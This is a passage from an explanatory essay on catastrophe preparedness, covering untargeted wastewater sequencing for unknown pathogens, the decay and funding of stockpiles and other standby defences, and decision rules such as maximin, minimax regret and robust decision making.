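| Ohio | $141,000 | $5.91 million | $11.8 million | Over $1 billion |

Norovirus is cheaper to detect because infected people shed so much of it in their faeces. The differences between places remain after adjusting for local infection rates, and Grimm and colleagues suspect that sewers and laboratory methods cause them. Someone planning for an unknown virus would not know which column applied and might not know which row did either.

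Laboratories can cut the cost by using molecular probes to pull chosen viruses out of the sample. With a panel of probes for about 40 respiratory viruses, the cost of detecting SARS-CoV-2 by the time 0.01% of people were infected fell to $287,000 in the Southern California data and $69,100 in the Northern California data. But the probes target only viruses chosen in advance. The share of fragments from norovirus, which was not on the panel, fell fivefold in one data set and rose 25-fold in the other. Grimm and colleagues warn that probes may make an unexpected pathogen harder to detect.

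### What the networks have found

SecureBio's sewage network is called CASPER, the Coalition for Agnostic Sequencing of Pathogens from Environmental Reservoirs. In *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States*, Justen, Rushford and colleagues (2026) released data from 1,206 samples that CASPER collected between December 2023 and December 2025. The samples came from 27 sites serving 13 million people in nine states. Each sample yielded about a billion pairs of readings, with one reading in each pair taken from each end of a fragment of genetic material.

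The estimates by Grimm and colleagues give a rough idea of what this depth can achieve. Based on the Northern California figures, a site that sequenced one such sample a week would detect a virus like SARS-CoV-2 after about 0.4% of its population had caught it. The Southern California figures put this at about 1.7%, and based on the Ohio figures the site would never detect the virus.

CASPER has done much better than this with some known viruses. By March 2026 it had found measles 21 times, once from a single case among more than a million people. Software can recognise measles from very few fragments, but it might need a hundred or more to notice an unknown virus. SecureBio cautions that nobody has counted the measles cases CASPER missed. Another American group, Lungfish Science, says in its *Lungfish 2025 annual report* (2026) that it found measles in the sewage of two states before doctors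 had reported any cases there.

An earlier version of the CASPER paper, *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the USA* (2026), also reports West Nile virus and the H5N1 bird flu virus, the latter in samples from the time of the first dairy cattle outbreaks. This is good evidence that untargeted sequencing can find viruses that a short list would omit. It is weaker evidence that the method can find new pathogens, because scientists already had genomes for all of these viruses.

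SecureBio's account of CASPER from late 2025 describes two kinds of flag, one for known pathogens and one for engineered sequences. The second has detected at least one engineered virus, a harmless one from vaccine research near one of the sites. A natural virus unlike anything in the databases might not trigger either flag.

Aircraft waste may be better to sample than city sewage. *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses* (McLaren, 2026) compares pooled toilet waste from planes at Boston's airport with sewage from a nearby treatment plant. Human viruses typically made up about 13 times as large a share of the aircraft samples, apparently because the waste had not travelled through miles of bacteria-lined pipes. If one person in 1,000 had Covid-19, the sequencing needed to detect it would cost about $1,000 in city sewage and about $75 in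 aircraft waste. The result comes from four days of samples at one airport. Aircraft samples also contain waste from far fewer people, so they are more likely to miss a rare infection.

### Why a few days matter

During exponential growth, the time gained by detecting an outbreak earlier is:

time gained = doubling time × log₂(later share infected ÷ earlier share infected)

If cases double every three days, detecting an outbreak when 0.1% of people are infected, instead of 1%, gives about ten days' more warning (3 × log₂(10)). In a city of a million people, an outbreak that began with one person would reach 1,000 infections after about 30 days and 10,000 after about 40. Those ten days would prevent nine out of ten infections if the authorities could stop the spread as soon as they knew about it, but none if nobody acted on the warning.

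| Cases double every | Time gained by detection at 0.1% instead of 1% | Growth during a 7-day laboratory delay | Growth during 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 10 days | 5 times | From one case to more than the world's population |
| 7 days | 23 days | 2 times | 20,000 times |
| 14 days | 47 days | 1.4 times | 141 times |
| 30 days | 100 days | 1.2 times | 10 times |

Real epidemics slow down as people become immune or avoid one another, so the largest figures are only a guide to how little time there is to respond.

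Laboratory delays use up much of the warning. CASPER's fastest result by March 2026 came seven days after the sample, and SecureBio thinks it could reduce this to five days and eventually three. Cutting the delay to three days would give four more days of warning. If cases were doubling every three days, a network would have to sequence about two and a half times as many fragments every week to gain the same amount of time.

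Deeper sequencing can still be worth the money. Based on the Northern California figures, detecting a virus like SARS-CoV-2 with 0.01% of people infected instead of 1% adds about $1.8 million a year to the cost of a site. At the same rate of growth, detection comes 20 days earlier, so each extra day of warning costs about $90,000 a year. That seems cheap for a few large cities or airports, given that Congress passed $5.73 trillion in Covid-19 relief, but the total cost would be large across thousands of sites.

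### Responding before anyone knows what it is

Vaccines and drugs take time to develop even after scientists have identified a pathogen. The *100 Days Mission* is an international goal of having safe and effective tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. Britain authorised the first fully tested Covid-19 vaccine 326 days after the virus's genome was published. Meeting the goal would save more than seven months, but the table shows that a fast-spreading disease could infect most of the world within 100 days if nothing slowed it.

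Bundibugyo virus, which scientists had known about for 19 years, has been an early test of the mission. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that in May there was no approved vaccine or treatment. At day 45 there was still no approved bedside test specific to the virus, according to *Ebola (Bundibugyo) Day 45* by IPPS, the secretariat that tracks the mission. The plans for a fast vaccine also rely on earlier research into the same family of viruses, so a vaccine for an unfamiliar family would probably take longer.

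Until a vaccine arrives, people have to rely on measures that block transmission whatever the pathogen is. If each infected person infects three others on average, an outbreak shrinks only when these measures prevent more than two-thirds of infections. One measure that prevents a third of infections reduces the average to two, so the outbreak keeps growing. Three such measures that work independently reduce it to 3 × (2/3)³, or about 0.9, so the outbreak dies out.

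Three kinds of equipment could protect people from almost any airborne infection:

- *Respirators* are close-fitting masks. The American N95 standard requires the material to stop at least 95% of the particles in a test that uses sizes which are hard to catch. They are ready to use now, though only if people wear them properly and someone has kept the stockpile in date.
- *Air cleaners* draw air through a filter that traps particles. Portable ones are widely available, but they give little protection to someone talking face to face with an infected person.
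- *Germicidal lamps* inactivate microbes with ultraviolet light. Older types can injure skin and eyes, so installers aim them above people's heads. Newer *far-UVC* lamps use a wavelength of about 222 nanometres, which barely penetrates skin and may be safe to shine on people within exposure limits. Their effect on microbes in test chambers is much better established than their effect on infections in ordinary buildings.

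The effects of air cleaners and lamps overlap, so they do not simply multiply. Suppose ventilation replaces the air in a room twice an hour, a filter adds the equivalent of four more changes, and lamps add the equivalent of six. In well-mixed air, the amount of virus is inversely proportional to the total number of air changes. Adding only the lamps would raise the total from two to eight and reduce the virus to a quarter. If the filter is already running, adding the lamps raises the total from six to twelve, which only halves the virus.

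All three also do little against diseases that spread by other routes. Ebola spreads mainly through contact with body fluids, so controlling it requires gloves and gowns for health workers, safe burials and a way to isolate patients. Cholera spreads through water, and malaria through mosquitoes. A country that prepared only for airborne disease would repeat Britain's mistake with influenza on a larger scale. Isolation and contact tracing work against diseases that spread by more routes, but they require a test or at least recognisable symptoms.

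### Slow diseases, false alarms and ignored warnings

Slow growth in infections is hard to detect. If infections double every 60 days, they rise by only about 8% a week. A count of 100 viral fragments will vary by about 10% through chance alone, so analysts would need months of data to be confident of the trend. HIV spread for decades before doctors recognised AIDS in 1981. HIV is also hard to track in sewage, since Grimm and colleagues could not rule out that some of the HIV they appeared to detect came from laboratory materials. SecureBio has studied monitoring donated blood, which might reveal slow-spreading infections sooner.

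Sequencing is better suited to detecting a disease that spreads quickly but causes no symptoms for months. It could find the pathogen before clinics noticed anything, as long as infected people shed it.

The search for unknown threats also produces false alarms. Suppose each of 27 sites has a 1% chance of a false alarm every week. The network would have about 14 a year. If a dangerous new pathogen appeared once in 20 years, there would be about 280 false alarms for every real event. A second test that dismissed 95% of them would leave about 14 per real event, few enough for officials to investigate properly. SecureBio now uses AI models for the first check of flagged fragments, which has cut human reviewers' work by about 80%.

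Some alarms are real detections with harmless explanations. During the 2026 football World Cup, the monitoring company Biobot and its partners sequenced 579 samples from 14 American sites. *A National Viral Radar for a Global Mass Gathering* (Matus and Harrison, 2026) reports that rubella appeared at one site. The amount stayed flat, whereas it would rise in a growing outbreak. The sequence matched a vaccine or laboratory strain, and a nearby company made rubella products. Biobot could not confirm the source because it had no PCR test for rubella in sewage. Even an agnostic system therefore needs a way to develop targeted tests quickly.

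Matus and Harrison, who work for Biobot and have an interest in its success, think the response now needs more investment than sequencing does. Their team reported worrying detections in under 12 hours on average, but health departments did not know how far to trust a faint signal or what to tell the public. The review *Improving utility and value of wastewater-based epidemiology data for community stakeholders* (2026) finds that many well-designed programmes have ended or gone underused because the people producing the data had too little contact with the people meant to use it.

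In 2013 Israel's monitoring programme found polio in sewage from the town of Rahat. The consortium recounts that health workers quickly began mass vaccination and eliminated the virus before it paralysed any children. They had an approved vaccine and knew what the result meant, but they would have neither advantage against a new pathogen. One remedy is to agree in advance on modest steps that a growth signal alone would trigger, such as testing patients with unexplained illness, sampling more often and distributing respirators to hospitals.

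Britain is putting another £3 million into sewage monitoring that can test one sample for many pathogens (UKHSA's *Sewage detectives* (2026)). Swiss scientists want to extend their sewage monitoring to unknown threats (Euronews' *How sifting through sewage could help scientists spot the next pandemic* (2026)). In the United States, however, the future of the CDC's sewage monitoring network was uncertain in July (Global Autoimmune Institute's *The Future of Wastewater Surveillance and Immune Research* (2026)).

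Early warning is least useful when a disaster begins everywhere at once. If attackers infected 1,000 people in each of 100 large cities, each city's outbreak would skip its first ten doublings, which would otherwise take about a month if cases doubled every three days. Sequencing might still detect the virus promptly, but by then no country could contain it at the source or easily spare help for its neighbours. Supplies people already had at home or at work would matter more than any warning.

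### Does "threat-agnostic" still assume a known threat?

The consortium argued that a pathogen could evade untargeted sequencing only if a sequencer could read none of its genetic material. BSE, one of Stirling's examples of ignorance, comes close to this because most scientists attribute it to prions, misfolded proteins that have no genome. The consortium's observatory would therefore have missed the disease itself, however much it sequenced.

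In practice, having a genome is not enough for a pathogen to be detected by these methods. It must also reach the sample, survive the laboratory's processing and either grow fast or resemble something familiar. A reviewer on PREreview, a site for comments on new research, said that one American sewage study should call its method "broad but reference-guided" because it used databases to classify what it found. "Threat-agnostic" is a fair term if it means that nobody has to name the pathogen beforehand. By the grades set out at the start, these systems deal with an unknown member of a known class, though the class is very large because it includes all pathogens with genomes.

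Similar methods could work for other hazards that begin small, leave a measurable trace and grow slowly enough for people to respond. The table gives rough judgements.

| Hazard | Where early signs might appear | Time to respond | General response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop disease or invasive species | Genetic material in rivers | Weeks to years | Destroy infested plants and restrict transport |
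| Harmful chemical in wide use | Sewage, blood samples and illness records | Months to decades | Suspend suspect products |
| Damage to the atmosphere | Long-running measurements | Years | Find the cause and limit emissions |
| Failure spreading through a power grid | Voltage and frequency | Seconds | Automatic isolation of regions |
| Large asteroid impact | None, unless astronomers are already looking for asteroids | None | Food reserves and refuges |

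Barron notes in *Scaling wastewater surveillance for global biosecurity* that sewage monitoring can detect chemicals as well as pathogens, so it already covers part of the second row. Ozone monitoring is a success for the third. British scientists had measured ozone above Antarctica since the 1950s, and by 1985 their records showed a severe loss every spring. Chemists had warned of ozone depletion in 1974 but had not predicted this hole. The method is limited for power grids because failures can spread too fast for people to stop, as they did in the Iberian blackout.

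The most general way to detect a new danger is to monitor the harm itself, for example by counting deaths. A rise in deaths could reveal a prion disease, a poison or something nobody has imagined, but this warning comes late. Suppose a disease kills 1% of the people it infects, three weeks after infection, and cases double every three days. By the time the first person dies, about 12,800 people will have caught it.

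## How unused defences decay

Stockpiled respirators, empty shelters and seed vaults are *standby defences*, which sit idle until a disaster. They may wait decades, so their failures can go unnoticed. A backup pump, for example, can seize up years before anyone tries to start it, whereas somebody would notice and repair a fault in a pump used daily.

### The arithmetic of hidden faults

Suppose hidden faults disable a backup generator at a constant rate *λ* of 2% a year. If nobody tests it, the probability that it still works after *t* years is:

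*P*(works) = *e*^(−*λt*)

After 50 years this is *e*^(−1), or about 0.37. Now suppose engineers test the generator every *T* years and repair any fault they find. The chance that it is broken rises from zero after each test to about *λT* just before the next, so the average is about half of that:

average unavailability ≈ *λT*/2

With yearly tests, the generator is out of action about 1% of the time. The formula slightly overestimates downtime when tests are far apart.

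| Time between tests | Average chance that it is broken | Chance just before the next test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.08% | 0.17% |
| 1 year | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 5 years | 4.8% | 9.5% |
| 10 years | 9.4% | 18% |
| 50 years | 37% | 63% |

Extra copies are a poor substitute for testing. After 50 years without a test, it would take ten generators to have a 99% chance that at least one works, and ten would be enough only if they failed independently.

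Tests can also take the equipment out of service. If each test shuts the generator down for two days, total downtime is lowest, at about 1.5%, when tests are about nine months apart. Testing more often would cause more downtime than it prevented.

A more serious problem is that a test may miss some kinds of fault. Engineers who start the generator every year but never run it at full load might miss a fifth of its faults. These undetected faults would build up at 0.4% a year, so after 50 years and 50 successful tests there would be an 18% chance that the generator could not do its job. This matters especially for unforeseeable hazards, because nobody knows what conditions to test for.

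### Expiry, leaks and lost skills

The constant 2% is a simplification. Drugs and respirators have expiry dates, so a stock bought all at once expires all at once. If the shelf life is five years, the owner has to replace a fifth of the stock every year to keep it fresh, and pays for it ten times over 50 years.

Storage adds to the cost. The United States keeps drugs, vaccines and equipment for health emergencies in its Strategic National Stockpile. About a third of the stockpile's spending in recent years went on storage and other costs besides the products, according to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2022), an audit for Congress. Buildings deteriorate too, as the leak at the Svalbard seed vault showed.

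Skills are harder to inspect than supplies. If a tenth of an agency's staff left each year, fewer than a third of those who handled the 2009 influenza pandemic would still have been there when Covid-19 arrived 11 years later. Written instructions can preserve some of what they knew, but instructions also go out of date. The American stockpile moved to a different agency in October 2018. GAO later found that officials had not updated the stockpile's main guidance document since 2014, so it did not reflect the move. Like many hidden faults, this one does no harm until a state official follows the instructions in an emergency.

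### Bacteria that stop making spores

Biologists have studied what happens to a standby defence over thousands of generations. Some bacteria can turn into spores, dormant forms that survive heat, radiation and starvation. This is a form of bet-hedging when only part of a population does it. The genes for making spores go unused while food is plentiful.

An unused defence can disappear even when losing it brings no advantage. For example, laboratory populations of the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* can lose the ability to make spores when they do not need them. Maughan and colleagues analysed five such populations in *The Roles of Mutation Accumulation and Selection in Loss of Sporulation* (2007). They found that random mutations alone were enough to explain the loss in four populations, and found evidence that natural selection had contributed in only one.

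Spore production can also fall quickly. Sagarin, Ouanemalay and colleagues moved bacteria to new batches of nutrients 11 times (*Phosphorelay changes and plasticity underlie the life history evolution of Bacillus subtilis*, 2025). Spore production had fallen by the fourth transfer and kept falling.

Selection may matter more in nature than it did in the 2007 analysis. Karakoç, Shoemaker and Lennon (2026), in *Evolutionary bioenergetics of sporulation*, estimate that forming a spore and later reviving it takes roughly 10% of a cell's energy budget. Reviving the spore takes nearly three times as much energy as making it. A cell that never makes spores saves almost all of this energy, but it still uses some to copy the idle genes every time it divides.

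That small cost can be enough for selection to act on. Karakoç and colleagues compare two ways of losing a gene. A deletion removes a stretch of DNA and saves the energy needed to copy it, while a substitution changes one genetic letter and saves nothing. The rate at which deletions spread through the population, relative to neutral substitutions, is:

relative rate = [2*Ns* ÷ (1 − *e*^(−2*Ns*))] × (deletion rate ÷ substitution rate)

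Substitutions arise nearly three times as often as deletions, so deletions spread faster than substitutions only if 2*Ns* is above about 2.6, where *N* is the effective population size and *s* is the advantage a deletion gives. In a population of 100 million, an advantage of about one part in 80 million would be enough. Karakoç and colleagues calculate that deleting a typical gene's length of DNA saves enough energy to pass this threshold.

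Bacterial spores have existed for nearly three billion years. Lineages have kept this defence where conditions keep changing and they use it often enough. Several groups have lost it, including the family that contains *Staphylococcus*.

### When spare genes persist

Duplicate genes have the same problem. If two genes do the same job equally well, an organism can lose either one without harm. Selection then does not remove damaged copies, so mutations should eventually disable one of the pair.

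Nowak, Boerlijst and colleagues (1997), in *Evolution of genetic redundancy*, worked out when a gene and its backup can both persist. They can if the backup also has a job of its own, or if the main gene fails often enough during development that some individuals in every generation need the backup. Suppose the main gene fails in one individual in 100,000, which is fatal without a working backup. If mutation disables the backup in one individual per million in each generation, about 90% of the population will have a working backup in the long run. If the main gene failed less often than mutation disabled the backup, selection would be too weak to preserve the backup.

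Many duplicated genes in yeast can still substantially cover for each other about 100 million years after the duplication. Dean, Davis and colleagues (2008) found this in *Pervasive and Persistent Redundancy among Duplicated Genes in Yeast* by deleting the genes singly and in pairs and measuring how fast the yeast grew. They grew the yeast in a rich medium, so each gene may still have a separate use in harsher conditions, which would help explain why both survived.

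Organisms lose redundancy much more easily when their surroundings rarely change. *Loss of Genetic Redundancy in Reductive Genome Evolution* (Mendonça, Alves and Pereira-Leal, 2011) examines bacteria with greatly reduced genomes, most of which live inside the cells of other organisms. As their genomes shrank, these bacteria tended to keep many different families of proteins but lose the duplicates within each family. A hospital under pressure to save money might similarly keep every department open but cut the empty beds in each.

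Unlike bacteria, people can choose to maintain a defence they have never used. But the officials who fund public defences answer to voters.

### Why voters reward relief

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending with votes in more than 3,000 American counties in the presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. The president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on disaster relief. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control, had no detectable effect on the vote.

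Healy and Malhotra also estimated the value of preparedness spending by checking whether counties that received more of it later suffered less damage. They found that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in total. Yet from 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness, while disasters caused $16.5 billion of damage a year.

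The gap between relief and preparedness spending grew. In the three years before the 1988 election, the government spent $5.00 per person on relief and $1.41 on preparedness. Before the 2004 election, it spent $68.18 on relief and $0.53 on preparedness. Including a new programme of grants to fire departments, set up mostly because of terrorism, would raise the 2004 preparedness figure to $3.55.

Healy and Malhotra suggest several reasons why voters behave this way:

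- Relief often goes directly to individuals, while everyone in an area shares a flood defence.
- Journalists report dramatic rescues more than routine preparations.
- Preparations may not prove useful until the president who paid for them has left office.
- Nobody can see the damage that would have happened without them.
- Voters may care much more about the present than about the future.

All of these would apply even more strongly to a global catastrophe. If a disaster strikes on average once in 50 years, the chance of one during a given four-year term is only about 8%, so a government that prepares will usually have nothing to show for the money at the next election.

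The $15 estimate does not apply to global catastrophes, though, because it comes mainly from ordinary floods, storms and fires. The government also did not distribute the money at random, so other differences between counties may explain part of the effect. The finding about voters is in dispute too. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* argues that legislators underestimate public support for preparedness. Both findings could be true if people favour preparedness when asked but do not think about it when they vote.

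### The respirators that nobody replaced

During the influenza pandemic of 2009, the American stockpile sent out 85 million N95 respirators. Congress had funded them through emergency spending approved in 2007 and 2009, according to The Press Democrat's *Face masks in the national stockpile have not been substantially replenished*. In mid-2009 the manufacturers' trade group called for "immediate action" to restock. The manufacturers stood to profit, but they were right about the shortage. When Covid-19 began, the stockpile held about 13 million N95s (Fortune, 2020), 15% of the number it had sent out in 2009.

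From 2015 to 2021 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) committed nearly $5 billion of its regular funding to medical supplies for the stockpile, about three-quarters of it for anthrax and smallpox. GAO found that between 2015 and 2019 HHS made no purchase of protective equipment worth more than $1 million. HHS therefore neglected respirators partly because it chose to put defences against predicted threats first.

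Officials also expected the market to supply respirators. *The Strategic National Stockpile Was Not Positioned to Respond Effectively* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2023) explains that the stockpile gave priority to products that nobody could buy commercially. Hospitals and manufacturers used "just-in-time" systems that kept as little stock as possible, and the states had no stockpiles. Each group relied on another's reserve, as Sagan's guards rely on their colleagues. Some hospitals ended up buying protective equipment from paint stores and beauty salons.

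The staff and their procedures were ready and distribution worked well, but the warehouses held too little. Between 11 and 24 March 2020, staff sent out 90% of the supplies useful against Covid-19, including about 12 million N95 masks.

After the pandemic began, HHS committed about $5.5 billion of relief money to protective equipment and ventilators for the stockpile. In the previous five years, it had committed about $33 million to ventilators. But regular funding soon fell short again. For 2022, officials estimated the stockpile needed $1.8 billion to maintain its inventory and buy newly developed products, and Congress provided $845 million.

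After the Cold War, Sweden dismantled most of its civil defence, including its emergency food stores. Finland kept a national agency that holds reserves of grain and fuel, funded by a charge on energy use. This protected funding probably helped the reserves last, but Finland also has a long border with Russia, so its voters had a constant reminder of what the reserves were for.

### Rebuilding in 2025 and 2026

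Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 led many European countries to rebuild such defences. GPPi's *Strengthening Resilience Across NATO* (2026) lists Sweden's revival of "Total Defence", which prepares civilians as well as the armed forces, and Estonia's "data embassy", a backup of government data held abroad.

In June 2025 NATO members agreed to spend 5% of GDP a year on defence by 2035. Of this, 1.5% of GDP can go to related investments such as civil preparedness, infrastructure protection and the defence industry. For a country with a GDP of $1 trillion, the 1.5% share is $15 billion a year, more than eight times what officials thought the whole American stockpile needed in 2022.

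It is unclear how much of the money will pay for new resilience. The Atlantic Council's *NATO’s spending pledge is no invitation for creative accounting* points out that the agreement did not define what counts towards the 1.5%, so governments could meet the target by relabelling existing civilian programmes. Members reported their resilience spending for the first time at the Ankara summit in July 2026, according to Eurelectric's *Joint Critical Infrastructure Statement on NATO Resilience* (2026). These reports make neglect easier to spot only if countries count the same things.

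NATO has also published its resilience requirements for the first time, after a decade of circulating them among governments. Pringle (2026), in *Amid worldwide doomsday prepping, NATO publicly shared its resilience requirements*, describes the version released in September. It covers seven areas:

- continuity of government, including a protected crisis centre
- energy supplies
- the movement of people, including a "mass influx"
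- food and water in a sustained crisis
- mass casualties and health crises, with stocks of blood and medicines
- civil communications
- transport

These requirements exist mainly because of the threat of war, but they also promote general resilience because most of them describe services that a country must keep running whatever disrupts them. A hospital with its own power and a stock of blood, for example, is better prepared for both a missile attack and a solar storm.

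Pringle reports that the Pentagon wants every major American base able to run for 90 days without outside help, and that Britain has advised households to store items such as bottled water, cash and pet food. Such supplies would help in the first weeks of many disasters but would not last through years of failed harvests.

All this rebuilding followed a threat that voters could see. The defences will be harder to maintain if relations with Russia improve and finance ministers look for savings, as they did in Sweden in the 1990s.

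### What it costs to keep a defence working

*Rotation* means using the oldest supplies in daily work and replacing them with new ones. It avoids most of the waste from expiry, but the extra stock, storage and handling still cost money. In 2020 and 2021, HHS committed $1.1 billion to contracts under which suppliers store equipment and distribute it when needed. A supplier with regular customers is well placed to rotate its stock.

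Ordinary demand limits how much a country can rotate:

largest stock without waste = yearly use × shelf life

If hospitals normally use 20 million respirators a year and each lasts five years, they can stockpile at most 100 million without some expiring before use. Smallpox vaccine has almost no everyday use, so nearly all of a stockpile will expire on the shelf.

Drills can find faults in plans and skills that inspecting a warehouse would miss. They take up staff time and disrupt normal services. Surprise drills are more disruptive but also more realistic, because nobody can borrow equipment or read the manual the night before. A drill is useful only if there is time to act on the results. In August 2019 American officials spent four days rehearsing for an influenza pandemic and found that the country could not make or import enough protective equipment. They sent their partners a report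 on the exercise in January 2020, the month the first American cases of Covid-19 appeared.

Drills can also make a defence narrower. For almost two decades most federal exercises had been about influenza, and planners assumed that doctors would recognise cases by their symptoms. The HHS Office of Inspector General found that they had therefore made no plans for mass testing, which proved vital against a virus that people could spread before they felt ill. Drills can avoid this by specifying what has failed but not why. Staff might learn on the morning of a drill that half their colleagues are absent and no deliveries will arrive for a month.

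*Legal duties* cost the government little if firms have to hold the reserves, but the firms will pass the cost on to customers. A duty also needs someone to enforce it. American law requires a yearly review of the stockpile, yet officials did not complete one in 2017, 2018 or 2019. The next two reviews failed to meet most of the requirements in a 2019 law because HHS had not updated its procedures. NATO's requirements may be weaker still, since NATO describes them as a way for members to measure their own preparedness.

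*An endowment* is a fund whose investment income pays for upkeep, so that the defence does not depend on each year's budget. The fund has to be large:

size of fund = yearly cost ÷ yearly return after inflation

A fund earning 3% a year would need $60 billion to cover the American stockpile's annual cost of $1.8 billion. Future governments might also take the money. In 2021 HHS moved $850 million from the stockpile to a programme for unaccompanied migrant children. It later replaced the money from Covid-19 relief funds, which were available only because a pandemic was under way. Putting the fund under independent trustees would make it harder to raid, but also harder to redirect if the trustees were protecting against the wrong things.

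The remaining option is *capacity that is useful in normal times*. Heinrich Böll Foundation (2026) recommends spending NATO's 1.5% on projects that serve several government departments at once, because budgets are tight. Home insulation, for example, lowers heating bills every winter and keeps people warm for longer if the gas supply fails. Such projects may pay for themselves, and their users will complain if they stop working. They are similar to backup genes that also have a function of their own.

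Regular use keeps equipment and skills in working order, but the amount held in reserve still depends partly on what is rewarded in normal times. The surplus that a catastrophe would require then looks like waste. American hospitals used respirators every day, so their staff knew how to wear them and their suppliers stayed in business. But the hospitals were rewarded for stocking only as many as they needed that week.

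Daily use also preserves only the equipment and skills that the daily work needs. Beer sales keep a brewery open, but they give its owners no reason to keep equipment for making emergency food, or to reject a cheaper production line that can make only beer. A government that wanted to rely on the brewery would have to pay for the equipment separately and order a batch of food without warning every few years to check that the staff could still make it.

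## Decision rules for hazards without probabilities

A government that pays a brewery to keep emergency food equipment accepts a definite cost for a benefit of unknown probability. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such choices, and the rules often lead to different decisions. Applying them all to one example is the easiest way to see why.

Suppose a government can afford one of three plans. Targeted defence prepares for one foreseen hazard, general defence builds general resilience, and the mix spends some money on each. The table gives the loss under each plan, including the plan's cost, in arbitrary units.

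| Plan | Foreseen hazard strikes | Unforeseen hazard strikes | Nothing happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted defence | 5 | 90 | 2 |
| Mix | 20 | 60 | 4 |
| General defence | 40 | 45 | 6 |

### The worst loss and the greatest regret

The statistician Abraham Wald proposed choosing the option whose worst outcome is the least bad, a rule known as *maximin*. The worst loss is 90 with targeted defence, 60 with the mix and 45 with general defence, so a planner who follows this rule chooses general defence. According to Sniedovich's *Anatomy of a Misguided Maximin/Minimax Formulation of Info-Gap's Robustness Model* (2008), classical decision theorists treat seeking robustness as almost synonymous with using maximin and its variants.

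Maximin needs no probabilities, but a planner who uses it also has to ignore any that are available. If the foreseen hazard had a 90% chance of striking and the unforeseen one only 1%, general defence would lose 37.0 on average and targeted defence 5.6, yet maximin would still select general defence. Maximin also gives no guidance if the worst conceivable hazard would be equally bad under every plan. Adding a column for a hazard that causes a loss of 500 under every plan would give all three plans the same worst case. This is a serious problem for existential hazards, because it is easy to imagine one that would kill everyone whichever plan was chosen.

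Leonard Savage, another statistician, suggested comparing plans by their *regret*. A plan's regret is the loss it leads to minus the smallest loss that any available plan would have led to in the same circumstances.

| Plan | Regret if foreseen hazard strikes | Regret if unforeseen hazard strikes | Regret if nothing happens | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted defence | 0 | 45 | 0 | 45 |
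| Mix | 15 | 15 | 2 | 15 |
| General defence | 35 | 0 | 4 | 35 |

A planner who minimises the greatest regret chooses the mix. The extra hazard that causes a loss of 500 under every plan would not change this choice, because a loss that no plan reduces adds no regret.

But the choice can depend on options that nobody wants. Suppose an official suggests spending the whole budget on sealed refuges, which would lose 90 to the foreseen hazard, 10 to the unforeseen one and 20 if nothing happens. The greatest regret with refuges is 85, so everyone rejects them. Their small loss to the unforeseen hazard still raises the mix's greatest regret to 50, while general defence's stays at 35, so the planner would now switch from the mix to general defence.

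### How the choice changes with the probabilities

If planners have probabilities, they can choose the plan with the lowest expected loss, as in the earlier example of a town dividing its budget between floods and earthquakes.

| Chance of foreseen hazard | Chance of unforeseen hazard | Targeted | Mix | General | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 2.94 | 4.88 | 7.07 | Targeted |
| 10% | 15% | 15.50 | 14.00 | 15.25 | Mix |
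| 5% | 30% | 28.55 | 21.60 | 19.40 | General |

If the foreseen hazard has a 5% chance of occurring, targeted defence is best when the chance of an unforeseen hazard is below 8.3%, the mix is best between 8.3% and 17.1%, and general defence is best above 17.1%. A planner who believes only that this chance is between 1% and 30% could therefore justify any of the three.

One old suggestion is to treat all the possibilities as equally likely when there is no reason to favour any of them. The average losses are then 32.3 for targeted defence, 28.0 for the mix and 30.3 for general defence, so the mix is best. Now suppose the planner splits the unforeseen hazard into two columns, one for biological hazards and one for all others, with the same losses in each. Each of the four columns now has a probability of a quarter, and general defence is best, with an average loss of 34.0 against 36.0 for the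 mix. The choice of strategy can therefore change with how the planner groups the hazards, even when the hazards themselves are the same.

### Robust decision making

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) offers a method for *deep uncertainty*, in which analysts do not know, or the parties cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. All three worked at RAND, an American research organisation, where Lempert and Popper had struggled in the early 1990s with climate change and the transition of eastern Europe's communist economies.

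Their method, *robust decision making*, looks for a strategy that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a very wide range of futures. It works roughly like this:

1. Analysts and the people affected list the actions available, the uncertainties outside their control, the ways in which these might interact, and the measures by which different people would judge success.
2. A computer model combines them into hundreds to millions of scenarios. Each scenario pairs one guess about how the world works with one strategy.
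3. Someone proposes a strategy, and the computer searches for scenarios in which it does much worse than an alternative.
4. The analysts revise the strategy, often by letting it change as new information arrives, and repeat the search.
5. They ask people to imagine surprises that break with current trends, add these to the model and test the strategy again.
6. They describe the futures in which the strategy still fails, so that decision-makers know what they are betting on.

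Lempert and colleagues demonstrated this on economic growth and the environment in the twenty-first century, with RAND experts standing in for the people affected. They judged the results by four sets of values and found that no fixed strategy was robust. They then tried strategies that set an environmental target and adjust policy to reach it. The first failed badly in some futures. The most promising was a "safety valve" strategy, which sets targets for ten years ahead and adjusts policy every year to meet them without exceeding a cost limit. Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005), in *Shaping the Future*, suggest the same mechanism for reducing greenhouse gas emissions.

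That exercise was a demonstration, and Lempert and colleagues say it was not detailed enough to support policy recommendations. Water managers have used the method for real decisions. In a 2012 study of the Colorado River, the United States Bureau of Reclamation and RAND analysts simulated the river's management under thousands of combinations of future flow and demand, identified the conditions under which supplies would fail, and then tested packages of remedies. Some measures, such as conserving water, were worth starting in nearly every future, while some of the more expensive projects could wait for signs that the river was drying.

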